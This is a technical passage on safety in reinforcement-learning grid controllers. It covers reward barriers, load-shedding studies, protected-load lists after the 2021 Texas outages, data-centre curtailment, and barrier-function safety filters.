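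The next design replaced the adjustable weight with a barrier. Vu, Mukherjee and colleagues (2021), in *Barrier Function-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, subtract this term from the reward, multiplied by a fixed weight:

B = Σ 1 / (V_i − V_limit)²

V_i is the voltage at substation i. As it approaches the limit, B grows without bound. The paper argues that because training keeps improving the expected reward, the reward cannot fall toward minus infinity, and so the voltage cannot reach the limit. It therefore concludes that voltages will "almost surely" (with probability one) stay within bounds.

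The proof doesn't exclude violations, even in the simulator, because the barrier is equally steep on both sides of the limit. With a limit of 0.90, voltages of 0.91 and 0.89 both give a term of 10,000, and a voltage of 0.80, further below the limit, gives only 100. A simulation moves in small time steps, so voltage can jump across the limit without landing on it. The limit also jumps from 0.8 to 0.9 half a second after the fault, which can leave a voltage of 0.85 below the new limit with a penalty of only 400. Other terms in the reward penalise low voltage, but by finite amounts.

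Both designs encode safety only in the reward. The only hard constraint caps the controller's actions at 20% per step, and nothing checks the resulting voltages after training. The laboratory published the barrier design as a conference paper, *Barrier Function-based Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Control of Power Systems*, whose title no longer includes the word "safe", though the abstract still does.

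*Data-driven Under Frequency Load Shedding Using Reinforcement Learning* (Justin and Paternain, 2024) describes a controller that sheds load to control frequency on a simulated 60 Hz grid with 68 substations and 16 generators. It may shed load at the seven substations with the highest demand, 5% at a time, in up to four steps. An operating condition counts as safe if frequency would stay between 59.5 and 60.5 Hz after every fault on a list.

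The reward is the negative of the load shed, plus λ whenever the condition is safe. Justin and Paternain start from a formal constraint on how often the grid must be safe, but set the level below 100% because they think 100% may be too ambitious. They then choose λ by trying several values. The table gives the share of unsafe conditions that the controller made safe, as checked by full simulation.

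| λ | Made safe | Load shed, relative to λ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 55.5% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 76.8% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 78.6% | 1.6 |
| 10 | 89.6% | 1.8 |
| 20 | 92.2% | 2.0 |

Soft constraints always trade safety against something else. Here, more safety required more load shedding, and even the highest weight left about one in thirteen conditions unsafe.

Unlike a relay, the controller works from power flows instead of measured frequency, and it sheds load until a classifier predicts that the grid would survive the listed faults. Using a classifier in place of full simulation cut training from 125 hours to under one hour, but it makes the controller dependent on the classifier and the data behind it.

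Justin and Paternain tested this by removing the data from a quarter of the substations. One type of classifier then rated 99% of its controller's results safe, although full simulation showed that only 83.6% were. Another type, which takes the layout of the grid into account, rated 88.2% safe, close to the true figure of 89.6%. An operator who chose the wrong type might not find out until data went missing in an emergency. The effect of missing data is more contained with relays, because a relay that loses its sensor affects only its own circuits.

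### What came later

More recent designs tend to move safety out of the reward. *AC-aware Optimization Framework for Under-Frequency Load Shedding* (2025) uses no reinforcement learning and treats shedding as an optimisation problem in which frequency may not fall below 58 Hz at any time step and must settle between 59.5 and 60.7 Hz. These constraints are hard only within the model. *AC Dynamics-aware Trajectory Optimization with Binary Enforcement for Adaptive UFLS Design* (2025) takes a related approach in which each load is either on or off, as a breaker requires.

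Learned controllers for ordinary operation have changed in the same direction. In *Generative Autonomous Grid Control* (2026), the reward penalises overloaded lines and out-of-range voltages a hundred times as heavily as operating cost. This penalty only guides training, and separate checks enforce the limits once the controller is running.

*RL2Grid* goes further and allows no load shedding at all, though it allows line overloads up to a set total. A run ends as soon as generation fails to meet demand. This gives the controller a strong incentive to avoid shedding but none to keep enough load on the relay stages, because no run continues past the first stage. That requirement has to be added as an external constraint, such as N_k ≥ p_k × D.

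### Precision against predictability

In the worked example, a perfect controller would have shed 6 GW instead of 6.3 GW. At the British ratio of customers to megawatts, that extra precision would have kept the power on for about 390,000 more customers.

But even a low failure rate cancels the gain. Suppose the learned controller sheds exactly 6 GW when it works and loses the whole 30 GW when it fails. It breaks even with the relays on average load lost at a failure rate of 0.3 / 24, or 1.25%. If a total blackout also lasts ten times as long as a round of shedding, the break-even rate drops to about 0.1%. Justin and Paternain's best controller fell short in 7.8% of cases. Most of those would not have been blackouts, since their standard of 59.5 Hz is strict, but 7.8% is still far above 0.1%.

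Establishing such a low rate would also be difficult, because large shedding events are rare. In the 25 years before 2019, Britain had only one comparable coincidence of generator losses, in May 2008. Engineers would therefore have to test a learned controller almost entirely in simulation, and simulations had failed to predict several of the problems that occurred in 2019. Hornsea's controls became unstable at an output where earlier studies had predicted no trouble, and generators disconnected at 49 Hz for reasons their owners may not have known. Fixed relays did not depend on predictions of these problems, because they responded to frequency alone.

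Predictability also has drawbacks. A scheme designed for winter evenings sheds the wrong amount of load on a sunny afternoon, and will keep doing so until someone changes it. An optimiser can also easily exploit fixed settings, as happened in the Spanish island case.

Machine learning can provide much of its benefit without controlling the breakers. A forecasting model could predict the net demand on each circuit a day ahead, and an optimisation program could then assign circuits to stages so that each stage holds its planned share. The relays would keep their fixed frequencies. If the forecast were wrong, a stage would shed somewhat too much or too little, and the next stage would still be available. People or other programs can check the model's results because it has hours to produce them, whereas a controller that replaced the relays would have about a second to act.

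## Protected loads

A load-shedding relay cannot distinguish a hospital from a shopping centre, so the people who assign circuits to relays have to. A protected load is a consumer that shedding must spare or disconnect last. As a hard constraint on a learned controller, or on staff who disconnect customers by hand, protection looks simple:

x_k = 0 for every feeder k that supplies a protected load

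A feeder is the line from a substation to a neighbourhood or a large site, and x_k is 1 if feeder k's breaker is open and 0 if it is closed. The hard part is knowing which feeders the rule covers. In Texas in February 2021, most of the gas facilities that investigators later surveyed were missing from the lists of protected loads.

### Reasons for protection

The most obvious reason to protect a load is that cutting its power could harm people. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) gives Texas's definition of a critical load, which includes hospitals, police and fire stations, water and wastewater plants, and homes with life-sustaining equipment.

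Other loads are protected because the grid itself needs them, including control centres, the pumps and fans inside power stations, and the electric compressors that move gas to those stations. Suppose a feeder carries 20 MW, including a 2 MW compressor that supplies a 300 MW gas power station. Opening the feeder's breaker relieves the grid by 20 MW at once. When the gas left in the pipeline runs low, the grid loses 300 MW of generation, and the shortage is 280 MW worse than if the breaker had stayed closed. A learned controller whose reward covers only the next few minutes would learn that opening the breaker helps, because the 300 MW loss comes too late to affect the reward.

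Protection can also come from a contract or a policy. Texas counts military facilities as critical, and a factory might pay extra for a supply that is never interrupted. Some customers instead agree to be disconnected first in return for cheaper power. FERC and NERC advise critical gas facilities not to buy power on those terms.

The consequences of cutting off a protected load depend on why it was protected. A factory can be compensated for a broken contract, and a hospital may manage for some hours on its own generator, but losing a compressor that supplies gas to power plants makes further shedding necessary.

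### Who keeps the lists

*Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* defines a high priority significant grid user only as one with special conditions for disconnection and reconnection, and leaves each country to decide who qualifies. Unless national law already defines these users, the transmission operator proposes a list of them or the principles for drawing one up. The national regulator, or another body the country has chosen, then has six months to decide on the proposal. The regulation doesn't require the operator to consult the public on this proposal, though it does for several others.

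The significant grid users in the regulation are mostly larger generators and consumers connected directly to the transmission grid, so a hospital on a local network may depend on national rules for its protection.

Britain has a register of protected sites under the government's Electricity Supply Emergency Code. In a long shortage, network companies would disconnect areas in turn for a few hours each, and the sites on the register would keep their supply.

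In North America, local network companies choose which circuits to disconnect. The standards in force in 2021 required grid operators to minimise the overlap between circuits they disconnect by hand and circuits that relays disconnect automatically. In Texas, circuits with critical loads were not supposed to be in either group. However, an industrial site such as a gas pipeline facility counted as critical only if its owner had notified the local network company. ERCOT, the Texas grid operator, did not know about sites whose owners had not.

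### Texas, February 2021

Severe cold reached Texas and its neighbours in the second week of February. Over thirteen days, 1,045 generating units broke down, lost output or failed to start, mostly because equipment froze or fuel ran short. On the evening of 14 February, demand in Texas reached a winter record of 69,871 MW. Soon after midnight, generators began failing faster than ERCOT could compensate.

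| Time, 15 February | Event | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 a.m. | ERCOT declares an emergency and calls on customers paid to cut demand | 59.958 Hz |
| 1:20 a.m. | First order to disconnect customers, 1,000 MW | 59.944 Hz |
| 1:26 a.m. | Frequency recovers briefly | 60.001 Hz |
| 1:45 a.m. | Orders reach 2,000 MW | 59.820 Hz |
| 1:50 a.m. | Orders reach 5,000 MW | 59.496 Hz |
| 1:54 a.m. | Lowest point | 59.304 Hz |
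| 1:55 a.m. | Orders reach 8,500 MW | 59.306 Hz |
| 2:00 a.m. | Orders reach 10,500 MW | Rising |
| 2:02 a.m. | Frequency is back to normal | Above 60 Hz |

The Texas grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. Generators in Texas have to stay connected for only nine minutes below that frequency. If it had stayed there for another 4 minutes and 37 seconds, relays could have disconnected about 17,000 MW of generation and perhaps blacked out the whole grid.

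Automatic load shedding disconnected only 276 MW. The lowest recorded frequency was 0.004 Hz above the first-stage setting of 59.3 Hz, close enough to trip some relays. Low inertia was not the problem, since the grid had at least 254 gigawatt-seconds of stored energy and ERCOT considers 94 critical. Frequency fell by only 0.31 Hz in the five minutes before 1:49 a.m., which gave operators time to act manually.

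The worst shortage came later that evening, when manual shedding peaked at 20,000 MW. Shedding lasted more than 70 hours in all. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days. At least 210 people died, most from causes connected with the outages, such as hypothermia and carbon monoxide poisoning. Protection also failed in places. The city of Denton had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations after it lost its gas supply.

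### Gas sites missing from the lists

Gas-fired power stations depend on wells, processing plants and compressors that increasingly run on electricity. When local companies opened feeders to save the grid, they also cut power to some of these sites. Less gas then reached the power stations, and the shortage of generation grew. FERC and NERC conclude that manual shedding contributed to the fall in gas production, and that ERCOT had not anticipated this.

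Nobody knows how much the deliberate power outages contributed to the fall in gas production. At its lowest, Texas gas production was 70% below its January average. Across the affected states, FERC and NERC attribute 58% of the decline to freezing and related weather problems, and between 21.5% and 23.5% to loss of power, with the figure differing between passages. The loss-of-power figure includes outages that occurred when ice and wind brought down power lines, and nobody could separate these from the deliberate ones.

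The timing suggests that shedding aggravated the gas shortage but was not its main cause. Of the gas-fired units that ran short of fuel, 60% had trouble before ERCOT disconnected any customers. In the 24 hours from 9 a.m. on 14 February, most of which preceded the shedding, loss of power accounted for 18.1% of the lost gas production. On 17 February, when production was lowest, it accounted for 21.6%. The share rose only slightly, although the total loss was larger.

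After a similar cold spell in 2011, investigators had already named load shedding as one of three main causes of lost gas production. They recommended that grid companies review which gas facilities were critical loads.

### The rules that followed

In February 2024, the US regulator FERC approved EOP-011-4, a revised standard for emergency operations. FERC's *Order Approving Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* calls it essential to protect the gas facilities that serve gas-fired generation. According to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Extreme Cold Weather Reliability Standards EOP-011-4 and TOP-002-5* (2024), transmission operators must now identify critical gas loads in their plans and give them priority. Certain local network companies must have their own load-shedding plan.

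The standard covers both automatic relays and manual shedding. According to Camacho's *Extreme Weather Reliability and Compliance*, the Texas enforcement body reads it as requiring transmission operators each year to identify and notify every company that has to help with emergency shedding. The organisations that balance supply and demand must also keep critical gas loads out of programmes that pay customers to switch off in extreme cold. This exclusion covers a case that a ban on opening certain feeders would miss, where a compressor stops under a contract its owner signed to save money.

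Camacho says transmission operators must consider how load shedding affects gas facilities. This duty does not ban disconnecting them, so in the terms used earlier, protection under EOP-011-4 is a priority rather than a hard constraint.

### Why the rule is hard to encode

A breaker disconnects a whole feeder, so protecting one customer protects everyone else on that feeder. If a 1 MW clinic is on a 10 MW feeder, protecting the clinic exempts all 10 MW from shedding. At that ratio, critical customers who use 4% of a grid's electricity could exempt 40% of its load. Remotely controlled switches at individual sites would reduce the load exempted unnecessarily, but they cost money, and sending commands to thousands of them takes longer than tripping a relay.

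Lists also go out of date. A network company may move a hospital to another feeder during repairs, or a gas company may replace an engine-driven compressor with an electric one. An annual update can miss such a change for up to a year, and in Europe a revised list may need another six months for approval. A learned controller that checks every action against the list will still open the wrong feeder if the list is wrong. Its designers could make it treat any feeder with a recent, unconfirmed change as protected, though this leaves even less load available to shed.

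Disconnecting protected sites that have their own generators is also risky, because a generator may fail to start or have to stop early. During the 2021 emergency, grid companies north of Texas took a similar approach, sparing gas facilities unless they could confirm that a site had its own supply. If 100 hospitals each have a generator that starts 99% of the time, and all of them lose their grid supply, there is a 63% chance that at least one is left without power. A generator with 24 hours of fuel would have run out about a third of the way through the load shedding in Texas. Emissions rules can also limit running hours, so FERC and NERC advise gas companies to arrange for quick waivers.

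Protecting loads also makes it harder to share outages fairly. Operators try to rotate outages so that each area loses power for only an hour or so. In Texas, at least 25% of load had to remain available for automatic relays to shed, and critical feeders could not be disconnected. At the peak, ERCOT needed to keep about 28% of load disconnected manually. Local companies had so few other circuits that they struggled to rotate outages. They also had to disconnect some of the circuits reserved for the relays, which left less load for the relays to shed in a sudden fault.

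Suppose 40% of a grid's load is on protected feeders and another 25% is reserved for relays, leaving 35% for rotating outages. If 28% has to be off at all times, each customer in the rotation is without power 80% of the time, or 56 hours out of 70. If the protected share grew to 47%, only 28% would be left to rotate, so the same customers would have no power until the emergency ended.

### When two hard rules conflict

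Protecting loads can make the frequency limit impossible to meet. Suppose again that 40% of the load, or 12 GW, is protected in the 30 GW system with H = 4 s. Generators fail one after another during a freezing night, and operators disconnect all 18 GW of unprotected load, including the circuits reserved for relays. The remaining 12 GW of generation, running at full output, just supplies the protected load. If a 1.5 GW unit then fails, generation falls 1.5 GW short and there is no unprotected load left to disconnect.

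Holding the frequency now requires shedding 19.5 GW, or 65% of the original load, but the protection rule allows only 60%, so the problem is infeasible. Shedding the permitted 18 GW leaves a shortfall of 1.5 GW. The remaining machines store 10.5 × 4, or 42 gigawatt-seconds, so frequency falls at 50 × 1.5 / (2 × 42), or 0.89 Hz per second. After 2.8 seconds it reaches 47.5 Hz, below which generators in continental Europe may disconnect at once.

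If the controller refuses to open a protected feeder, the grid collapses and all 12 GW of protected load goes dark. If it sheds 1.5 GW, seven-eighths of the protected load stays on. The frequency floor therefore has to come first, for the sake of the protected customers themselves. A workable order is:

1. Keep frequency above its floor.
2. Disconnect as little protected load as possible, starting with the lowest class.
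3. Disconnect as little unprotected load as possible.

This order is lexicographic, so a later goal matters only when actions are equally good on all the earlier ones. If the controller instead used weights, with a protected megawatt counting ten times as much as an ordinary one, it would cut 1 MW of hospital load whenever that saved 11 MW of ordinary load. This could happen if shedding load at the hospital's location is especially effective at relieving an overloaded line.

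Ranking the protected loads is harder. Loads protected by contract can be disconnected first, because the contract holders lose mainly money. There is a good argument for ranking loads that the grid itself needs above even hospitals, since disconnecting the compressor in the earlier example would force another 280 MW of shedding, possibly including other hospitals. But a hospital without backup would suffer immediate and fairly certain harm, while the compressor's power station might get gas from elsewhere or have failed already. The argument for the compressor holds only if somebody has checked which power stations it supplies.

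Nobody can settle these questions in 2.8 seconds, so grid companies have to build the order of priority into the equipment beforehand. Even some protected feeders therefore need relays, set to trip at a frequency below the last ordinary shedding stage. No order of priority would help if the grid lost all 19.5 GW at once, because frequency would fall at more than 11 Hz per second.

### Who should set the order

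In North America, electricity companies, not gas companies, decide which gas facilities are critical. NERC's *Consideration of Comments* (2023) gave this answer after many commenters on the draft of EOP-011-4 asked who was responsible. Electricity companies know their feeders, and a gas company has an incentive to call all its wells critical. But an electricity company may not know which wells supply which power stations, which was the information missing in 2021.

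Ranking a dialysis clinic against a water pump is mainly a judgement about harm, and engineers have no special authority to make it. The European arrangement, in which the operator proposes and a regulator approves, seems better suited to such judgements, although the lack of public consultation weakens it. Regulators could consult the public and then set the classes of protected load and their order. Electricity companies would match sites to feeders, using data that gas companies have to supply.

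There is a fairly strong case for letting an AI choose which customers outside the protected classes to disconnect. Existing choices are hardly neutral, since they depend on where a company built its feeders. A program could track how long each area has been without power and plan a fairer rotation than tired staff can manage at night. *Commission Regulation (EU) 2017/2196* also requires emergency measures to have as little impact on users as possible, and a good optimiser could help with that.

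A controller set to minimise economic loss could endanger people. FERC and NERC cite an estimate by analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas that a lost megawatt-hour costs firms $6,733 and households $117.60. At these prices, the controller would weight a firm's supply 57 times as heavily as a household's, so it would keep offices lit while homes froze. FERC and NERC note that such calculations cannot put a value on the lives lost.

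The European regulation also requires non-discrimination and transparency. After manually disconnecting customers, the transmission operator must explain its reasons to the regulator within 30 days, which would be difficult if a neural network had chosen whom to disconnect. Texas already requires the circuits that relays disconnect to be spread across the state, regardless of which company sells the customers power.

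An AI could reasonably plan rotating outages hours ahead under similar limits. People would limit how long each customer could go without power and decide which facts about customers the AI may use. The AI would log its choices, and staff could check the plan before anyone lost power. It would divide up the outage hours without deciding whose supply matters more.

### Data centres as the first to go

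Data centres use a great deal of power at a single site, often on their own connection, so disconnecting one doesn't cut power to a neighbourhood. Many also have backup generators. Texas has gone furthest in taking advantage of this. Senate Bill 6, signed in June 2025, requires data centres and other large non-critical consumers on the Texas transmission grid to accept curtailment when ERCOT is shedding load, Utility Dive reports. A voluntary programme also pays consumers of 75 MW or more to reduce demand.

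The duty applies to sites connected after 31 December 2025. The Texas Legislature's *Large Load Demand Management Service* (2025) requires a utility to install any equipment needed for curtailment before connecting the customer. The law firm Pillsbury notes an exemption for critical industrial and natural gas facilities, which avoids repeating the mistake of 2021.

A separate provision of the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 6* (2025) lets ERCOT direct large customers to either start their backup generators or reduce their load once it has used all its market services except those that respond to frequency. On-site backup counts if it covers at least half of a site's demand, according to COMPASS (2025), a policy summary from the University of Texas. A controller that treats a 200 MW data centre as able to run entirely on backup might therefore overestimate the site's backup capacity by 100 MW.

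The first dispute under the law's rules on data centres that share a connection with a power station ended in July 2026. White & Case's *PUCT affirms curtailment authority over co-located data centers* describes a planned 260 MW AI data centre beside a 265.5 MW wind farm in the Texas Panhandle. A neighbouring data centre on the same connection already had to shed up to 265.5 MW on command. The developers argued that requiring the planned one to switch off too would count the wind farm's output twice.

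The Texas regulator disagreed, because if only one data centre switched off, the other would absorb the wind power and none of it would reach the grid. Both must switch off completely within 30 minutes of an order, without payment. The developers also objected that such fast shutdowns damage servers and may destroy data. The regulator treated this as a commercial risk they had accepted in return for a quicker connection. It will review the conditions after three to five years.

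Giving data centres thirty minutes to switch off would have helped in 2021 only if the order had come early. If they had been told to switch off when ERCOT declared its emergency at 12:15 a.m., they would have finished by 12:45, before the first households lost power. If the order had come at 1:20, they could have taken until 1:50, a minute before frequency fell below 59.4 Hz. Half an hour is far too slow for a sudden fault, so a data centre with this duty cannot replace load on the relay stages unless it also has relays.

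Data centres can also disconnect when they are not supposed to. Texas has approved standards that require them to stay connected through brief grid disturbances. According to E&E News' *Texas approves grid standards to keep data centers online*, the industry argues that ERCOT has no authority to regulate retail customers, and litigation is possible.

The amount of load involved is growing quickly. As of July 2026, large consumers had applied to connect more than 233 GW to the ERCOT grid, over three times the winter demand record set in 2021, although developers may never build many of these projects. In August, the Texas governor ordered an audit of every data centre in the queue, and ERCOT postponed the next phase of its connection studies.

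Some data centres may run hospital records or emergency call systems, and those need to be on the register like any other critical load. A data centre that runs a grid operator's learned controller also needs to be on it, because the controller could otherwise shut down its own computers during an emergency.

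## Safety filters that correct or block a proposed action

A safety filter is a separate program that enforces rules such as frequency bounds, reserve requirements and the list of protected loads. Before an action proposed by the learned controller reaches the grid, the filter checks it against these rules and passes, corrects or blocks it.

The filter needs the proposed action, current measurements and usually a model of the grid. It doesn't depend on how the controller chose the action, so engineers can keep the same filter when they retrain the controller.

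A filter can check the rules on reserve and load-shedding stages with arithmetic alone. To check a frequency limit, it has to predict the action's effect, using either a formula for the rate of change of frequency or a simulation.

### The barrier condition

Suppose frequency must stay above 49.2 Hz. A barrier function lets the filter act before frequency gets that low. Here the simplest choice is the distance to the floor:

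h = f − 49.2

This is positive inside the safe set and zero on its edge. The barrier condition limits how fast h may shrink:

dh/dt ≥ −αh

The designer chooses α, a positive constant in units of 1/second. Frequency is allowed to fall quickly when it is far above the floor, where h is large, but only slowly when it is close to the floor, and not at all when it is at the floor, where h = 0.

The fastest permitted fall is dh/dt = −αh, which has the solution h(t) = h(0) × e^(−αt) and so approaches zero but never reaches it. Every other permitted path stays on or above this curve, so a grid that starts inside the safe set remains there, which makes the set invariant.

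The swing equation turns the condition into a limit on the controller's actions. In the 30 GW system with H = 4 s, frequency changes by 50 × ΔP / 240 Hz per second, so the condition becomes:

ΔP ≥ −4.8 × α × (f − 49.2)

The table shows what this permits with α = 0.5 per second.

| Frequency | Fastest permitted fall | Largest permitted shortage |
|---|---|---|
| 50.0 Hz | 0.40 Hz per second | 1.92 GW |
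| 49.4 Hz | 0.10 Hz per second | 0.48 GW |
| 49.25 Hz | 0.025 Hz per second | 0.12 GW |
| 49.2 Hz | None | None |
| 49.1 Hz | Must rise by 0.05 Hz per second | Needs a surplus of 0.24 GW |

In the last row, a fault has already pushed frequency below the floor, so the condition requires frequency to recover. If H were actually 2 s, every figure in the right-hand column would halve, and a filter that still used the table's inertia would permit twice the shortage it should.

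The first row shows that at 50 Hz the filter would let the controller deliberately run 1.92 GW short, a larger shortfall than losing the largest unit would cause. The barrier condition only keeps frequency above the floor, so a controller can use up most of the margin without violating it. The reserve check is still necessary, and so is a second, tighter barrier for normal operation.

### Choosing α

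A small α makes the filter intervene early and gently. Suppose a 1.5 GW unit fails at 50 Hz and frequency starts to fall at 0.31 Hz per second. With α = 0.5, the fall first exceeds the filter's limit at 49.83 Hz, about 0.6 seconds after the fault. The filter must then bring in reserve, initially at 0.75 GW per second, and have 0.95 GW running two seconds later.

With α = 2, the filter does nothing until frequency reaches 49.36 Hz, about two seconds after the fault. It then needs reserve power to increase by 3 GW per second, which a large battery could manage but a steam turbine could not. The smaller α suits slower equipment but makes the filter interfere more often with harmless actions.

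The time between actions sets an upper limit on α. If the controller holds an action for T seconds and frequency falls steadily at the fastest rate permitted at the start, h drops to (1 − αT) times its starting value. It stays at or above zero only if αT is at most 1. For AGC signals two seconds apart, α can be at most 0.5, and at that limit one held action could take frequency exactly to the floor.

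### The smallest correction

When a proposed action u_p breaks the condition, the filter looks for the closest action that satisfies it:

minimise ‖u − u_p‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh and the limits of each device

Here u lists the outputs of all the devices the controller commands, and ‖u − u_p‖² is the sum of the squared changes. The problem is a quadratic program, which computers solve quickly. *Power System CBFs* (control barrier functions) by Albustami, Taha and Johnson (2026) reports average solution times of at most 0.27 milliseconds in tests on grids with up to ten generators.

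Suppose frequency is 49.4 Hz and the controller proposes outputs that leave the grid 0.80 GW short. The filter permits a shortfall of at most 0.48 GW, so it must add 0.32 GW. With two batteries available, the smallest correction adds 0.16 GW to each. If one of them can add only 0.10 GW, the other adds 0.22 GW. The filter leaves the rest of the proposal unchanged.

A megawatt helps frequency about equally wherever it comes from. Voltage responds more to nearby devices than to distant ones, and the smallest correction uses each device in proportion to its effect.

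"Smallest" means smallest in megawatts, regardless of harm. If the controller can also disconnect customers, the formula would allow taking 0.16 GW from hospitals as readily as from batteries. The filter must therefore also include the protected-load constraint, x_k = 0.

Sometimes no permitted action can satisfy the safety constraint. For example, at 49.25 Hz with a shortage of 0.50 GW, the filter has to find 0.38 GW. If the batteries have only 0.30 GW left, it falls 0.08 GW short. Albustami and colleagues give an exact test for this, in which the filter sets every device to whichever of its limits helps most and checks whether the total is enough. If it isn't, the remaining gap is the smallest violation any controller could achieve at that moment, and the filter can raise an alarm at once.

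Their filter then permits the violation but penalizes it through a slack variable, like the one with the penalty of 10^12 described earlier. Slack can leave a small violation uncorrected even when there is plenty of power. With a penalty weight of 100 and a single battery, the filter in the first example would add 317 MW instead of 320 MW and leave the other 3 MW as slack, because a tiny violation adds less to the objective than the last bit of correction would. A larger weight reduces this shortfall.

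Slack also determines which limit is relaxed when two conflict. Albustami and colleagues use the same weight for every limit, so the outcome depends partly on the units and scaling of each barrier function. An operator who wants frequency to take priority over voltage would have to build in that priority, for instance by solving for frequency first.

### Commands that act through other equipment

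The barrier condition assumes that a command changes df/dt immediately, which is nearly true of a battery. A command to a governor has to move a valve and then a turbine, so df/dt doesn't respond at first, and a filter that checks only df/dt can't tell whether the command is safe.

The usual remedy is to apply the barrier idea twice. Let g = dh/dt + αh, which is the margin by which the first condition holds, and require dg/dt ≥ −αg. Written out in full, this is:

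d²h/dt² + 2α × dh/dt + α²h ≥ 0

Suppose again that α = 0.5 and frequency is 49.4 Hz, now falling at 0.1 Hz per second, the fastest rate the first condition permits. The second condition requires the fall to slow by at least 0.05 Hz per second every second. In the 30 GW system, supply must therefore grow by at least 0.24 GW per second. The filter now sets a minimum rate at which reserve must arrive, and a governor command can influence that rate.

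Each additional piece of equipment between the command and the protected quantity adds a layer. Albustami and colleagues count, in their test grids, three layers for frequency and four or five for voltage, including a smoothing stage they add. Each layer requires another derivative of the grid model, so the filter depends on more of the model's details.

### A filter on automatic generation control

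In *Safe Reinforcement Learning-based Automatic Generation Control*, Mohamed, Nguyen and Kundur (2025) put a barrier filter around a learned controller at the AGC layer. They simulated two areas, each with one thermal and one hydro generator, joined by a tie line. Every two seconds, the controller received both areas' frequencies and the tie-line flow, and sent signals to the four generators.

The filter predicted each area's frequency half a second ahead and kept it within 0.4 Hz of nominal. Its barrier function was h = F² − f², where F = 0.4 and f is the predicted deviation, so it covered both high and low frequency. The filter's condition used a logarithm of h that grows without bound as the deviation nears the limit. Vu and colleagues built a similar barrier into the reward for emergency load shedding, but this filter applied it to each action before the action reached the generators.

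In a demonstration with slightly different settings, one generator received a faulty signal to keep raising its output, which would have pushed frequency more than 0.5 Hz too high. The filter levelled the signal off just in time to prevent this. When load in one area changed by 2%, the filter adjusted the signal again and frequency stayed within the limit.

In training, the filter only blocked actions. A blocked action ended the run and carried a 200-point penalty, while the penalty for an actual violation was 100,000 points. In about 1,000 runs, the filter blocked a few early actions, and no violation occurred. After a 5% change in load, the trained controller changed the generators' output less and disturbed the tie line less than a conventional controller did.

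The clean record is weaker evidence than it seems because the filter used the same linear model as the simulation, so its predictions could hardly be wrong. Each run also stopped as soon as the filter blocked an action, so training never showed whether the grid could recover afterwards. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that a deployed filter could correct the action or hand control to a validated controller, but they did not train with either method.

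The look-ahead also covers only the first half second of each two-second action. In the 30 GW system, suppose frequency is 49.3 Hz, the floor is 49.2 Hz and the controller proposes an action that leaves a 0.5 GW shortage. After half a second frequency is still 49.25 Hz, so a check of the predicted value alone would pass the action. After two seconds frequency has fallen to 49.09 Hz, which is below the floor. Mohamed and colleagues also limit how fast frequency can approach the floor, which rules out many such cases, but they don't prove that frequency stays above the floor for the full two seconds.

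### Adapting the filter to a changing grid

Inertia changes from hour to hour, and no single value of α suits every situation. *AdapSafe* (Wan, Sun and colleagues, 2023) therefore adjusts both the model and α while the filter is running. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates a quantity and its uncertainty, to learn the model's prediction errors from recent data. The filter lowers α when frequency is close to its limit and raises it when the danger has passed.

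Wan and colleagues tested this on a model of the British grid in 2030 with a frequency floor of 49.2 Hz. The learned controller adjusted the output of wind and solar plants after a loss of generation. In each of 50 test cases, they drew the size of the loss, the inertia and the governors' response at random. Some controllers had also trained on many versions of the grid so that they could adapt quickly to a new one (meta-learning).

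| Controller | Times below 49.2 Hz | Lowest frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, with imitated inertia | 54 | 49.053 Hz |
| Learned | 57 | 49.167 Hz |
| Learned, with meta-learning | 22 | 49.156 Hz |
| Learned, with barrier filter | 12 | 49.175 Hz |
| Learned, with both | 0 | 49.203 Hz |

The barrier filter without meta-learning had no violations in training but 12 in testing, which is a good reason to be cautious about the zero violations that Mohamed and colleagues report. The full system had no violations in either phase and adjusted the plants' output less than half as much as the filter without meta-learning did.

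However, its margin was only 0.003 Hz, and a true violation rate of about one case in seventeen could also produce no violations in 50 cases. Wan and colleagues call the result guaranteed safety, but the guarantee holds only while the slack variable in their optimisation is zero and the data-based estimates in its model are right. In tests with fixed values of α, the larger values let frequency fall below the floor.

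Wan and colleagues also store the controller's original proposal in the training data, rather than the corrected action, and subtract five times the size of the correction from the reward. If the data contained only corrected actions, every action would look safe and the controller would come to depend on the filter. The penalty encourages the controller to propose actions that need no correction.

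### Measuring the rate of change

A filter can avoid part of the modelling problem by measuring df/dt instead of calculating it from inertia. *Decentralized Control Barrier Function Filters for Frequency Containment With Inverters* (Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese, 2026) describes a filter that runs inside each inverter and uses only the local frequency and its rate of change. When frequency falls faster than the barrier condition permits, the inverter raises its output until the condition holds again. It withdraws the extra power as frequency recovers.

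Calculating the exact smallest correction would require a central computer with data on the state of every generator and load. The local filters approximate this correction without any communication between inverters. Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese prove a bound on how far frequency can deviate from the ideal path under this approximation.

The filters were tested on the standard 39-substation grid, with inverters in place of five of the ten generators. Load rose suddenly by 525 MW, and frequency at the inverters had to stay within 0.07 Hz of 60 Hz. Frequency fell below that band at several inverters without the filters, but stayed within it when they were used. The filters also kept frequency within the band when inverters replaced seven of the ten generators.

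This is stronger evidence than the AGC experiment because the simulation was far more detailed than the model used to design the filters. It included the inverters' internal controls and fast electrical effects that the model omitted. But the filters failed when some inverters reached their power limits, and when their reaction time was too long.

*Multi-time-scale Control of Power Systems* (2026) warns that calculating a rate of change by differentiating a measured frequency amplifies noise, and recommends designing the measurement and the filter together. A jump in the timing of the voltage wave can look like a fall of 2.8 Hz per second, as in the earlier example. At 50 Hz, a filter with a floor of 49.2 Hz and α = 0.5 permits a fall of only 0.4 Hz per second, so it would respond to the false reading by ordering power that the grid doesn't need.

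The same paper proposes barrier filters that correct AGC commands to keep lines within their limits. In its simplified network model, flows on the lines between areas change in proportion to the commands, which makes the smallest correction easy to calculate.

Ajeyemi and Dall'Anese added their filters to ordinary fixed controls. But the barrier condition doesn't depend on where a command comes from, so the same filters could check commands from a learned controller.

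### Voltage and frequency in one filter

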